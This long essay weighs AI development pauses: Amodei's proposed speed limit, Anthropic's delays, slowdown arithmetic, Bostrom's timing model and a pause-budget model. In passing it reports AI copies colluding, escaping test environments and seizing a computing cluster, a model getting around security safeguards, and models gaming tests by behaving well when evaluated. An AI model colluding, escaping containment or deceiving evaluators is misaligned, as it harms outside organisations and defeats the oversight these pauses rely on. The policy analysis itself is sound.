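Suppose developers pause for three months, evaluators find nothing alarming, and a foreign competitor catches up. Opponents of the next pause will cite this one for years. The lack of a disaster might mean that the models were safe, that the evaluators' tests were poor, or that someone quietly fixed a problem in time, and most people won't be able to tell which. Officials also have reason to fear a pause that finds nothing. Shulman gave the example of COVID-19 vaccines, which governments had to pay for before they were fully tested. A cautious official expects much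 more blame for buying a vaccine that fails than credit for buying one that works.

Grace's readers also disagreed about the comparison with the pandemic. One doubted that the world was as well prepared for another pandemic as it had been in 2020, because although scientists had learned a lot, opponents of lockdowns had had years to organise. This reader thought that doing something once makes it easier to repeat only if people broadly agree that it worked and was fair. Another replied that lockdowns disrupted almost everyone's life, while a pause in AI research would barely affect most people. That difference should make a public backlash to a research pause milder, but it is less reassuring about investors and companies, who would bear most of the cost and are better organised. A third reader put the odds that an early pause would help a later one at about 50-50, which is reasonable given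 how little evidence there is.

How much a false alarm hurts the chance of a later pause also depends on how the first one was justified. A government that announces a pause because catastrophe is near will look foolish if nothing turns up. If it announces an inspection instead, finding nothing is a useful result, as when engineers check an aircraft and find no cracks. Developers can also aim for results that do not depend on finding a dangerous model, such as a repaired security flaw or a better test. This would also answer Davidson's worry that an early pause would produce no visible benefit.

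### When a pause does not end

Matthew Barnett worried about the opposite outcome, an indefinite pause. In the 2023 debate that Scott Alexander reviewed, Barnett put the chance of this at between 10% and 50%, defining it as legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. Governments might pass such a ban openly, regulate strictly enough to have the same effect, or keep extending a pause they had meant to be short.

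Barnett's example of an extension was Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011, which was planned to last three months but became part of a phase-out of every German nuclear plant. He expected AI to follow this path by default, because he saw no way to prove a new system safe when it might be hiding its intentions. If companies had to supply such proof before resuming, he doubted that they could do so in decades, let alone six months. The prospect of a sudden jump in capabilities afterwards would give governments another reason not to lift the pause. People with different aims, such as protecting jobs, might also support keeping it.

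Barnett was unsure whether a brief pause would be good or bad, but he thought an indefinite one would probably do net harm. He argued that it would delay great gains in wealth and medicine, and that as training became cheaper, governments could enforce it only with worldwide surveillance.

If he is right about extensions, a first pause creates support for more pausing, so political will is not a fixed amount that gets used up. That is hard to reconcile with the fear that a first pause will discredit the next. Both fears can still make a first pause harder to obtain, since a company will oppose a six-week pause if it expects the pause to last ten years.

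The German case is less worrying than it looks, because Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement long before Fukushima, and the moratorium may have been an opportunity for people who already wanted a phase-out. Barnett himself listed several moratoriums that ended quickly, including the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974 and the 2014 halt to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. The condition for resuming seems to matter most. A pause that ends on a set date unless someone renews it is much less likely to become indefinite than one that ends when developers have proved their models safe. A single late pause could also become indefinite, and the risk is probably greater, because by then the models would be more frightening and harder to prove safe.

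Barnett also cited the 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing, which governments later turned into the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The moratorium collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed, yet within two years they had agreed to the treaty, which banned tests above ground. The failure of the first pause did not rule out a stronger second one. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments in the meantime, so the moratorium may deserve little of the credit for the treaty.

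## The argument for repeated short pauses

Developers who pause after every major capability step may have little time left for a long pause at the end. In return, they check each new model before they build on it, and they never have to guess which model is the last before transformative AI. The argument for this policy has four premises:

1. A new model's danger grows with the size of the untested step that produced it.
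2. Evaluation after each step catches some problems while they are small.
3. Nobody needs to know in advance which step will be decisive.
4. Practice makes later pauses more reliable.

Premise 1 favours small steps only if the danger grows faster than the size of the step. If a step four times as large is only four times as dangerous, developers who split it into four run the same total risk. If it is sixteen times as dangerous, splitting it removes three quarters of the risk. These numbers are invented, but one reason to expect something like the second case is that developers design the security, monitoring and tests for a new model largely around what its predecessor could do. Most of these precautions still work after a small step, and one can make up for another that fails, but several may fail together after a large step.

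The Hugging Face attack involved several failures in a row. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describe how copies of unreleased OpenAI models found a way to communicate and exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages. The copies shared software flaws they had found, used them to escape their isolated test environments, and took control of a computing cluster before attacking outside organisations. If evaluators had seen an earlier, weaker model passing messages between copies, OpenAI could have closed the channel before any model was able to exploit it. But there is no evidence that an earlier model did this, so the case only illustrates premise 2.

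Repeated evaluation also gives people several chances to find the same flaw. If a test has a 30% chance of catching a flaw that persists through four generations of models, four independent tests will catch it 76% of the time. But tests that share a blind spot are not independent. Models that recognise tests and behave well during them may pass all four.

Going slowly also carries risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. When the lab slows capability research, safety researchers have more time to learn before each new capability arrives, but people are also exposed to the dangers of each capability level for longer. In one scenario, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research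 early on cuts this to 51%, and the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research came within one percentage point of that result. The model limits how long the lab may delay any capability, so it does not cover much longer slowdowns, but it suggests that we should judge a short pause mainly by the safety work people do during it.

Premise 3 removes the hardest requirement of a single late pause, which is recognising the decisive step. Developers who stop after every step also stop after that one. But if they spread six months of pausing evenly over twelve steps, each pause lasts about two weeks, even the one after the decisive step, which needed six months. Repeated pauses therefore work best if someone can extend one when evaluators find something alarming.

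Practice matters because a pause is complicated to carry out. A company has to know which model is doing which job, cut off some uses without cutting off others, and convince outsiders that it has done so. Lifland considers even a 14-day wait good practice. Verifying a pause would require the kind of record that Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would log their computing jobs, with details such as the model and the amount of chip time, and independent auditors would check the log. A company that tries this during an unimportant wait can fix the gaps before it has to pause when more is at stake.

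### Amodei's five principles

The most developed plan for regular pauses is in Amodei's November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a US law based on five principles. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*.

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. They also disclose serious incidents.
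2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable, but it has to follow a set procedure.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** They check whether the company's safety practices are adequate and work as described.
4. **A speed limit.** Companies wait before they use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
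5. **Pacing the frontier.** Companies may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

The thresholds and the government's power to block a model could stop a company for as long as it fails to meet the standard. Under the speed limit, companies have to wait after every large step, even if evaluators find nothing wrong.

Amodei suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod, which operators lower into a nuclear reactor to slow the chain reaction. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, with no human involved, which he thinks may be possible soon.

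He still rejects pausing AI development as such. He thinks that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Daniel Eth, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine, or at least not one that nobody can turn off. But the waiting period, like the pretraining delay, is a pause in the narrower sense, and companies would repeat it with each major new model.

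### Anthropic's own delays

Anthropic's 14-day wait is an experiment and applies only to models that advance the frontier. Safety and security researchers can use such a model immediately, so for two weeks they have a better assistant than their colleagues in capability research do. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 days as a sign of commercial pressure. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

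Besides delaying pretraining until January, the company has put a hold on general releases of new frontier models. The hold lasts until its misuse classifiers improve, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, and some launches have slipped as a result. (A misuse classifier is a program that screens a model's conversations for dangerous uses.)

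| Measure | What it bars | What may continue | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait proposed for law | Using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models | Sales, and research with older models | After 60 to 90 days at first |
| Anthropic's wait | Using a model that advances the frontier for research on future capabilities | Safety and security work with the new model, and research with older ones | After 14 days |
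| Pretraining delay | Pretraining of the next model | Other research, and use of existing models | January at the earliest |
| Release hold | General release of new frontier models | Training and internal use | When the classifiers are good enough |

OpenAI had delayed training in September after an internal model got around its security safeguards, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. According to Amodei, Anthropic instead delayed training because it decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

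According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They came mainly from the teams that work on reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). The company is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders from the teams that build its models. It has also set up restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, using its own models to find many of them.

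The count of 18,000 flaws is a poor measure of how much security improved, since one serious flaw can matter more than thousands of trivial ones. Anthropic could also have fixed them while pretraining continued. But a company that improves its security before training a new model protects that model's weights from theft as soon as they exist. The staff transfers may have the most lasting effect, because the extra people will still be working on safety when pretraining resumes.

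Release holds can last much longer than six weeks. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons. A long hold is easier for a company that can use the model internally in the meantime.

### How much a wait slows development

If each generation of models takes *g* days to develop and the whole wait of *w* days adds to that cycle, the pace of development falls by *w* / (*g* + *w*). The table sets *w* to 14 days for Anthropic's experiment and 75 days for the middle of Amodei's proposed range.

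| Time between generations without a wait | Slowdown from a 14-day wait | Slowdown from a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 10% | 38% |
| Two months | 19% | 55% |
| One month | 32% | 71% |
| One week | 67% | 91% |

A fixed wait has more effect as research gets faster. Without one, developers who cut the time per generation from four months to two go from three generations a year to six. With a 75-day wait, they go only from 1.9 to 2.7. However fast research becomes, the limit is about five generations a year with a 75-day wait and about 26 with a 14-day wait.

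The intervals may already be shrinking. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) described the company as developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. A wait that barely slows development in 2026 could therefore become a significant limit under the same rule.

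But it is generous to assume that the whole wait adds to the cycle, because researchers can keep working with the previous model and start training another before the wait is over. The ceiling of five a year therefore applies only to a chain in which each model helps to build the next, and doesn't limit how many models a company can train with older tools.

Gould and Bostock (2026) modelled the effect of repeated waits in more detail in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI research might accelerate. They estimated that 60-day waits would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days in total, and 14-day waits by 37. The total delay was only two to three times the length of a single wait because the AI that researchers were already using was only slightly worse than the new one.

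Lifland's estimates are similar. He projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay the automation of white-collar work by about four weeks. He assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. On these projections, the waiting period alone would provide a few months, not the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for.

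### What people can learn in two weeks

Häggström makes a similar complaint with simpler arithmetic. He assumes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer control its models, and that no progress occurs during the waits. Six waits of 14 days would then gain 84 days, which he considers absurdly little compared with stopping work on the technology.

A short wait can still be worthwhile if people use it for work that fits in the time. Fist and Khan mention a US government programme that gives 30 days of early access to new models, so that defenders can find and patch software vulnerabilities before attackers have the same tools. They also report an experiment on an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own ideas for five to seven days and improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with similar time managed 23%.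 If this is typical, researchers could finish two such projects during a 14-day wait. But many alignment problems, unlike the one in this experiment, have no measurable score to improve.

Other work takes longer than two weeks. Fist and Khan think it would be much harder to "patch" society against engineered viruses than to patch software. A flaw that appears only after months of ordinary use will not appear in a two-week test. Evaluators can prepare tests while the model is still in training, but they will mostly prepare for dangers they already know about. A 14-day pause is therefore long enough to run a planned set of tests and fix some of the problems found. If the tests reveal something nobody understands, developers need to be able to extend the pause, and Anthropic has not said what finding would make it do so.

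People who mainly want delay could instead limit the computing power used for capability research. In the blog version of their proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a limit of 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a very rapid run of AI improving AI) by a year. They expect even that to be insufficient and would use the year to set up a more lasting policy. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate such a cap as similar to or slightly better than a wait. Ideally they would use both, because the cap slows research immediately and the wait does more in the long term.

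A cap also avoids repeated stopping and restarting, but it gives evaluators no guaranteed period when a new model can't be used for capability research. A cap is therefore a poor substitute for repeated pauses if the purpose is to check each step before building on it.

### Which model counts as a new step

Anthropic's wait applies to models that advance the frontier, and Amodei's proposed law would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities". Both standards leave some cases unclear. A developer can improve a model through post-training every week, and no single update may look significant, but after twenty updates the model may be far more capable without ever having triggered a wait. Companies would also have a reason to describe each advance as modest. A supporter of pacing whom Mowshowitz quotes admitted to having no idea how to measure the speed limit.

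One solution is a rule based on a model's age, which elifland and romeo call a deployment lag. A company with a two-month lag may use only models that are at least two months old for its AI research. Nobody has to decide which updates are major, because every update has to wait. Another version also allows newer models if they are no more capable than the company's best model from two months earlier, but this again requires evaluators to measure capability. The age rule is harder to apply to a model that the company trains continuously, since someone must decide when to start counting its age.

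Fist and Khan would put more weight on what the company is doing. They propose that pacing, if it is ever necessary, should apply to specific kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks. The government would set thresholds through careful analysis and encourage companies to move people and computing power to other work, such as spreading existing AI through the economy, improving controls on models, or making society more resilient. They argue that these limits need not slow innovation overall.

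They also think thresholds could help people compromise. Someone who doubts that AI research will ever accelerate dramatically gives up little by accepting a limit that applies only if it does. Whether it will is uncertain. Fist and Khan report that the length of engineering tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every seven months, and that METR's simple forecast is that AI will perform more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But they say it is unclear how much current automation speeds up progress, and that shortages of computing power or data could slow progress down.

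For this reason they want the government to prepare now and restrict research only if the danger appears. That avoids waits that turn out to be unnecessary, but it gives up the practice that regular pauses provide. It also relies on officials noticing the threshold in time, which regular pauses were supposed to make unnecessary. A short wait now, with a longer one once research crosses a threshold, would keep some of the advantages of both approaches.

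### Danger in approved increments

If evaluators compare each model only with its predecessor, they may approve every change and still end up with a system they would have rejected at the start. The risks also add up. At five generations a year, evaluators would approve 20 models in four years. If each has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 33%.

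A waiting period alone does nothing about this, because the company may proceed when the time is up, whatever the evaluators found. Amodei's capability thresholds are meant to address that, since a model that crosses one has to meet a fixed standard and not just resemble the last model. Lifland supports letting the government block training and deployment. But he expects disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature, and he prefers limits on computing power for research.

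Mowshowitz (2026) makes a more basic objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He calls Amodei's view the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, which holds that the risks become acceptable if developers do their jobs well and are moderately cautious. He thinks Amodei asserts this more than argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from economic and social effects. But he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence, and he objects to the company racing towards it to set an example for others.

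If Mowshowitz is right, repeated pauses could give false reassurance. Evaluators would find leaks, bugs and weak classifiers, the company would fix them, and each success would make the next step look safer than it was. The fixes would still be useful, but a record of well-run pauses would be poor evidence about the first model that can defeat the tests. Evaluators could guard against this by deciding beforehand what result would make them refuse the next step, and by refusing if they cannot tell whether a model is hiding something. However, a short pause could easily become indefinite under such a rule.

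Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on two safeguards against a weak national standard. They want a federal law on frontier AI to set a minimum that states can exceed, and they want companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the law. A company that courts can still hold responsible for an approved model has some reason to investigate dangers that the evaluators missed.

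### Who bears the cost

A voluntary wait sets the leading company back the most. Anthropic's rule applies only to models that advance the frontier, so even a rival with the same rule would not have to wait while catching up. If each generation takes four months of work and the whole wait is again added to the cycle, a 14-day rule means about 38 days of waiting a year. A 75-day rule means about 139 days, which is more than most leads among American companies. This may be why Amodei recommends the longer wait as a law but has adopted only the shorter one. Häggström considers that indefensible, because he thinks a company on course to destroy the world should slow down whatever its rivals do.

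A legal requirement would spread the burden more evenly, but some companies would still lose more than others. A company that relies heavily on its newest model for research would lose more than one that relies on people or has better access to chips. A company with many customers could keep earning from the new model during the wait, while one that exists mainly to do research could not. The leading companies might even benefit. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) grants that their calls for pacing may be sincere but points out that extra time would also help them deal with the overhangs that rapid model advances have created.

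Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay, so investors did not treat the delay as a disaster. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and the price might react very differently to a 90-day wait after every model.

A US law would not bind foreign competitors, but they would gain less than a full day for each day that American companies wait. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. Chinese developers would have less capable American models to distil, or train their own models on the output of, and worse algorithms and weights to steal. The size of the effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, and it would shrink if Chinese companies responded by doing more of their own research.

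## Calculating when to pause and for how long

Proposed pauses tend to come in round numbers, such as 14 days, 90 days or six months. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has instead tried to calculate the best length for a single pause between building human-level AI and putting it to full use. His method cannot show whether developers would do better to pause several times, but a very simple model can. The result depends on a few facts that nobody has measured.

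### Launch now or never

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. Waiting for a better surgeon could make the operation safer, but the patient may die of the disease first.

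Bostrom takes a "person-affecting" stance, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An "impersonal" stance would also count everyone who might live in the future. He leaves analysis from the impersonal stance to possible later work.

His first calculation allows only two options, launching immediately and never launching. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, everyone's yearly risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07%, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. After a failed launch, everyone dies. If *x* is the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

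(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

This figure is so high mostly because the assumed benefit is so large. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good. Never launching is also a weak alternative to compare against, since developers could launch later, when the risk is lower.

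### Waiting for a safer launch

Bostrom's next model allows for delay. People face a yearly risk of death *m₀* (1/40) before the launch and *m₁* (1/1,400) after a successful one. The probability of catastrophe starts at *p₀*, and safety work shrinks it at a steady rate *r*. If developers launch after *t* years, expected remaining life is

(1 − e^(−*m₀t*)) / *m₀* + e^(−*m₀t*) × (1 − *p₀*e^(−*rt*)) / *m₁*.

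The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. The total is highest if developers launch as soon as the risk falls to (*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*).

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, this threshold is about 19%. At that level, another year of work would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and roughly four in five of them would have lived if developers had launched at the start. The gain and the loss are about equal, so further waiting does not help.

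These are some of the delays the model gives:

| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The wait is longest when safety progress is moderate. Fast progress shortens it because the work is soon done, while very slow progress often removes the reason to wait, since people would die of other causes while the risk barely fell.

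Bostrom then adds further assumptions one at a time. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years without these assumptions. It rises to 11.3 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, because centuries of extra life then count for less. It falls to 6.7 years if life after the launch is also twice as good. Adding a realistic dislike of gambling with one's life brings the delay to 8.4 years, when even a cautious person in this model would accept a 21% chance that everyone dies.

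People who reran the calculation every year would not postpone the launch for ever, even if they always had about 40 years left, because the threshold stays the same while the risk falls towards it. But real people may not follow the rule. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another moment. A single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion could delay a launch indefinitely in the same way.

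### The pause after AGI

In the model so far, developers could launch at any time. Bostrom's most relevant version splits the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas, is technically ready to deploy. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that point and full deployment.

He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of Phase 2, because researchers can finally test the actual system and use it to help with their work. They will try the best ideas first, so he divides the pause into four sub-phases with falling rates of progress:

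- **2a** lasts 0.3 years (3.6 months), and risk falls at a rate of 70% a year.
- **2b** lasts one year, at 25% a year.
- **2c** lasts five years, at 5% or 10% a year depending on the scenario.
- **2d** continues indefinitely, at 2% a year.

Researchers cut the risk by 48% over the first two sub-phases combined. The next table gives the best pause length when progress in 2c is 10% a year. The starting risk is what people would face if developers could launch AGI today, and safety work in Phase 1 also lowers it by 10% a year.

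| Time until AGI | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already available | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 10 years | None | 3.6 months | 1.0 year | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | None | None | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

The figures 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years keep appearing in the table because Bostrom assumed that safety progress slows at those points. If the first burst of progress lasted a year, many of the 3.6-month answers would change. The table therefore supports the general rule of pausing while safety work is going quickly and ending the pause when it slows, much better than it supports any particular number of months.

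The model also gives some reason to hurry *before* the pause. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in five years and the starting risk is 20%. If developers could have AGI immediately, they would do best to take it, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, took a similar lesson from the paper in *Import AI 445*, writing that slowing down might make sense at the very end but is risky.

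This is the strongest form of premise 1 of the argument for a single late pause, but Bostrom assumes the windfall rather than deriving it. In his model, the first sub-phase goes just as well whether developers rushed to AGI or researchers had five years to prepare their tests. The decision-maker can shorten Phase 1 but not lengthen it, so the model excludes a pause before AGI. These results therefore do not show that one late pause beats several short ones.

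Others expect the final pause to take much longer. Rodriguez and Cox describe a scenario called Plan A, in which governments pause in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms top human experts. In that scenario, alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months, and the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody solves it. In Bostrom's terms, Plan A's planners expect a smaller windfall or insist on a much lower risk before development resumes.

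### When the length depends on what people find

The delays Bostrom has calculated so far assume that everyone knows how risky the system is. He also models the case where the risk is unknown. The starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, and researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The probability that a system fails a test equals its current risk, so a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes four times out of five.

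Even tests this weak help. If AGI is five years away and progress before it is 10% a year, the best fixed pause is 1.5 years, and the average risk at launch is 15.1%. With tests, developers wait 3.0 years on average, and the risk at launch falls to 11.5%. If AGI is already available, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because developers can stop waiting when a system keeps passing. The risk at launch rises slightly, but people are better off overall because fewer die during the wait.

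The best plan in this version is a rule for responding to evidence, with no fixed date. That supports the earlier conclusion that someone must be able to extend short waits. But in the simulation, developers always act on the test results, and AI systems never hide anything from the tests.

The best length for a pause also depends on how dangerous the waiting period is. If AI that is close to AGI doubled the ordinary death rate, for example by making bioweapons easier to build, the best pause would be shorter. With AGI already available, slow progress in 2c and a starting risk of 20%, it would fall from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. If medicine improved so much that few people died while waiting, the best pause would be much longer. With the same assumptions but a starting risk of 50%, it would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

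### Badly run pauses

All these figures are for a pause that works as intended. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Governments might exempt national security, which would push AI work into military programmes with less public oversight. Companies might spend their time on paperwork that does nothing to reduce the real dangers. A pause could also leave people exposed for longer to threats that better AI would have helped them fight, and the system for enforcing it could make governments more authoritarian.

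The equations leave out the harms a pause might cause, which could easily outweigh its benefit. In the model, a 1.3-year pause cuts a 20% risk to about 10%. If the pause also drove development into secret military projects, and this added ten percentage points of risk, the overall risk would not fall.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause alone and use up its lead, because this needs no new enforcement system and ends on its own when a rival catches up. But he estimates current leads at a few months, which may be enough for sub-phase 2a but not for a pause of 1.3 years, so a developer acting alone usually cannot carry out the pause that is best under the model.

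### Whose lives count

The most common objection is that the paper leaves out future people. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds this especially troubling because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to make the case for caring about them. He accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey", which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. In his view, readers will come away with an argument for speed, while Bostrom can tell critics that he only worked out what one moral view implies.

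Bostrom gave roughly that answer to another reader. He thinks the person-affecting stance is worth studying separately because it may be part of a more plausible view, though he would not argue that it is correct or that he endorses it all things considered. He conceded that people might well misuse the paper. He wrote in it that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

The answer depends heavily on the choice of stance. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay without discounting was 9.4 years. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In Bostrom's formula, they could then wait about 20 years, which would lower the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. If other disasters had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year (an invented figure), someone who cared only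 about whether humanity survives would wait about 38 years and launch at a risk just under 1%. This assumes that safety work would keep reducing the risk by 10% a year for all that time, which is doubtful.

Similarly, an older paper, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), found that it could be rational for humanity to accept risks of a few percent, and that people who mainly value their own survival should accept more. So people who agree on all the technical facts may still want pauses that differ by decades.

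Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of extinction in return for a much longer life. When a reader made a similar point about the surgery comparison, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the decision, and that an analysis can help the patient make it, regardless of who ought to have the final say.

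This is a good reply for one patient, but superintelligence would be like a single operation on eight billion people. The paper explains that people who are old, sick or poor have reason to want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. No length of pause would suit all of them, and we can't decide whose interests should yield by averaging over the whole population.

Another dispute concerns the paper's footnote 21, where Bostrom explains that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. One reader argued that if a 97% risk of killing everyone is worth taking, then so is a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. Most people would find that plan horrifying, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the gamble, since the survivors could rebuild.

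Bostrom answered that the 97% figure shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected numbers are the same. The reader accepted the first point but replied that the problem also affects the later models, in which developers often launch with a large risk remaining. The reader is right about that, because any method that only adds up expected years of life will treat the two plans as equal, whatever the percentage.

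### Dividing a pause budget

To compare one pause with several, we need a model that allows early pauses. The model below is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented.

Developers pass through three stages on the way to transformative AI and can pause at each. They have 21 months of pause time in total. A pause of *t* months produces alignment progress equal to the stage's yield times √*t*, so a pause four times as long achieves twice as much. The yields of the three stages are 1, 2 and 4, on the assumption that researchers learn more from later models and get more help from them.

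| Plan | Months at each stage | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Best split | 1, 4 and 16 | 21.0 |
| Last two stages only | 0, 4.2 and 16.8 | 20.5 |
| Equal pauses | 7, 7 and 7 | 18.5 |
| One late pause | 0, 0 and 21 | 18.3 |

In the best split, the last month of each pause adds the same amount, so moving time between stages gains nothing. This happens when the time at each stage is proportional to the square of its yield. A stage with twice the yield should get four times as much time.

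The best split therefore gives most of the pause time to the last stage. A single late pause is 13% worse than this split and slightly worse than three equal pauses. It would be only 4% worse than the best split if the yields were 1, 2 and 8, but 26% worse if they were 1, 1.5 and 2. Early pauses can be nearly ignored only if the last model is expected to be far more useful than the one before it, rather than modestly better.

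### Start-up time

Stopping and restarting takes time. If each pause loses a fixed number of months this way, progress with the best division of the remaining time is:

| Months lost per pause | One pause | Two pauses | Three pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.3 | 20.5 | **21.0** |
| 2 | 17.4 | **18.4** | 17.7 |
| 4 | **16.5** | 16.1 | 13.7 |

If the start-up loss is two months, the first pause is not worth taking. If it is four months, developers do best to save the whole budget for a single pause at the end. More generally, with these yields, two pauses beat one if the budget is more than six times the loss, and three beat two only if it is more than 23 times the loss.

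Those ratios are a problem for anyone with little time for pauses. With six months in total, a single late pause is best if starting a pause takes more than a month. Three pauses are best only if starting each one takes less than about eight days. So a 14-day wait after every model makes sense only if the company has prepared nearly everything beforehand.

Practice could reduce the loss. Suppose the first pause loses four months but later ones lose only two. Two pauses are then worth 17.3, compared with 16.5 for one. The early pause is worthwhile partly because it makes the late one more efficient, as supporters of repeated pauses expect.

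### Findings that go out of date

The model also assumes that progress made at every stage remains useful at the end. If half of what researchers know becomes obsolete each time a new stage begins, the first two yields shrink to 0.25 and 1. The best split is then worth 18.9, barely more than the 18.3 from a single late pause. Once each pause loses more than about five weeks to start-up, the single late pause is best.

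Early pauses are therefore better spent on general methods than on patches for one model's particular weaknesses.

### A late pause that may not happen

The calculations so far assume that the late pause will happen, but developers might miss the right moment or be unable to stop. The next table shows the best plan for different chances that the late pause happens, ignoring start-up time.

| Chance that the late pause happens | Best split in months | Expected progress | All 21 months saved for the end |
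|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1, 4 and 16 | 21.0 | 18.3 |
| 75% | 1.5, 6 and 13.5 | 17.1 | 13.7 |
| 50% | 2.3, 9.3 and 9.3 | 13.7 | 9.2 |
| 25% | 3.5, 14 and 3.5 | 11.2 | 4.6 |

If the late pause has an even chance of happening, the middle stage should get as much pause time as the last. Uncertainty has a large effect because halving the chance of the late pause halves its expected yield, and the time it should get depends on the square of that yield.

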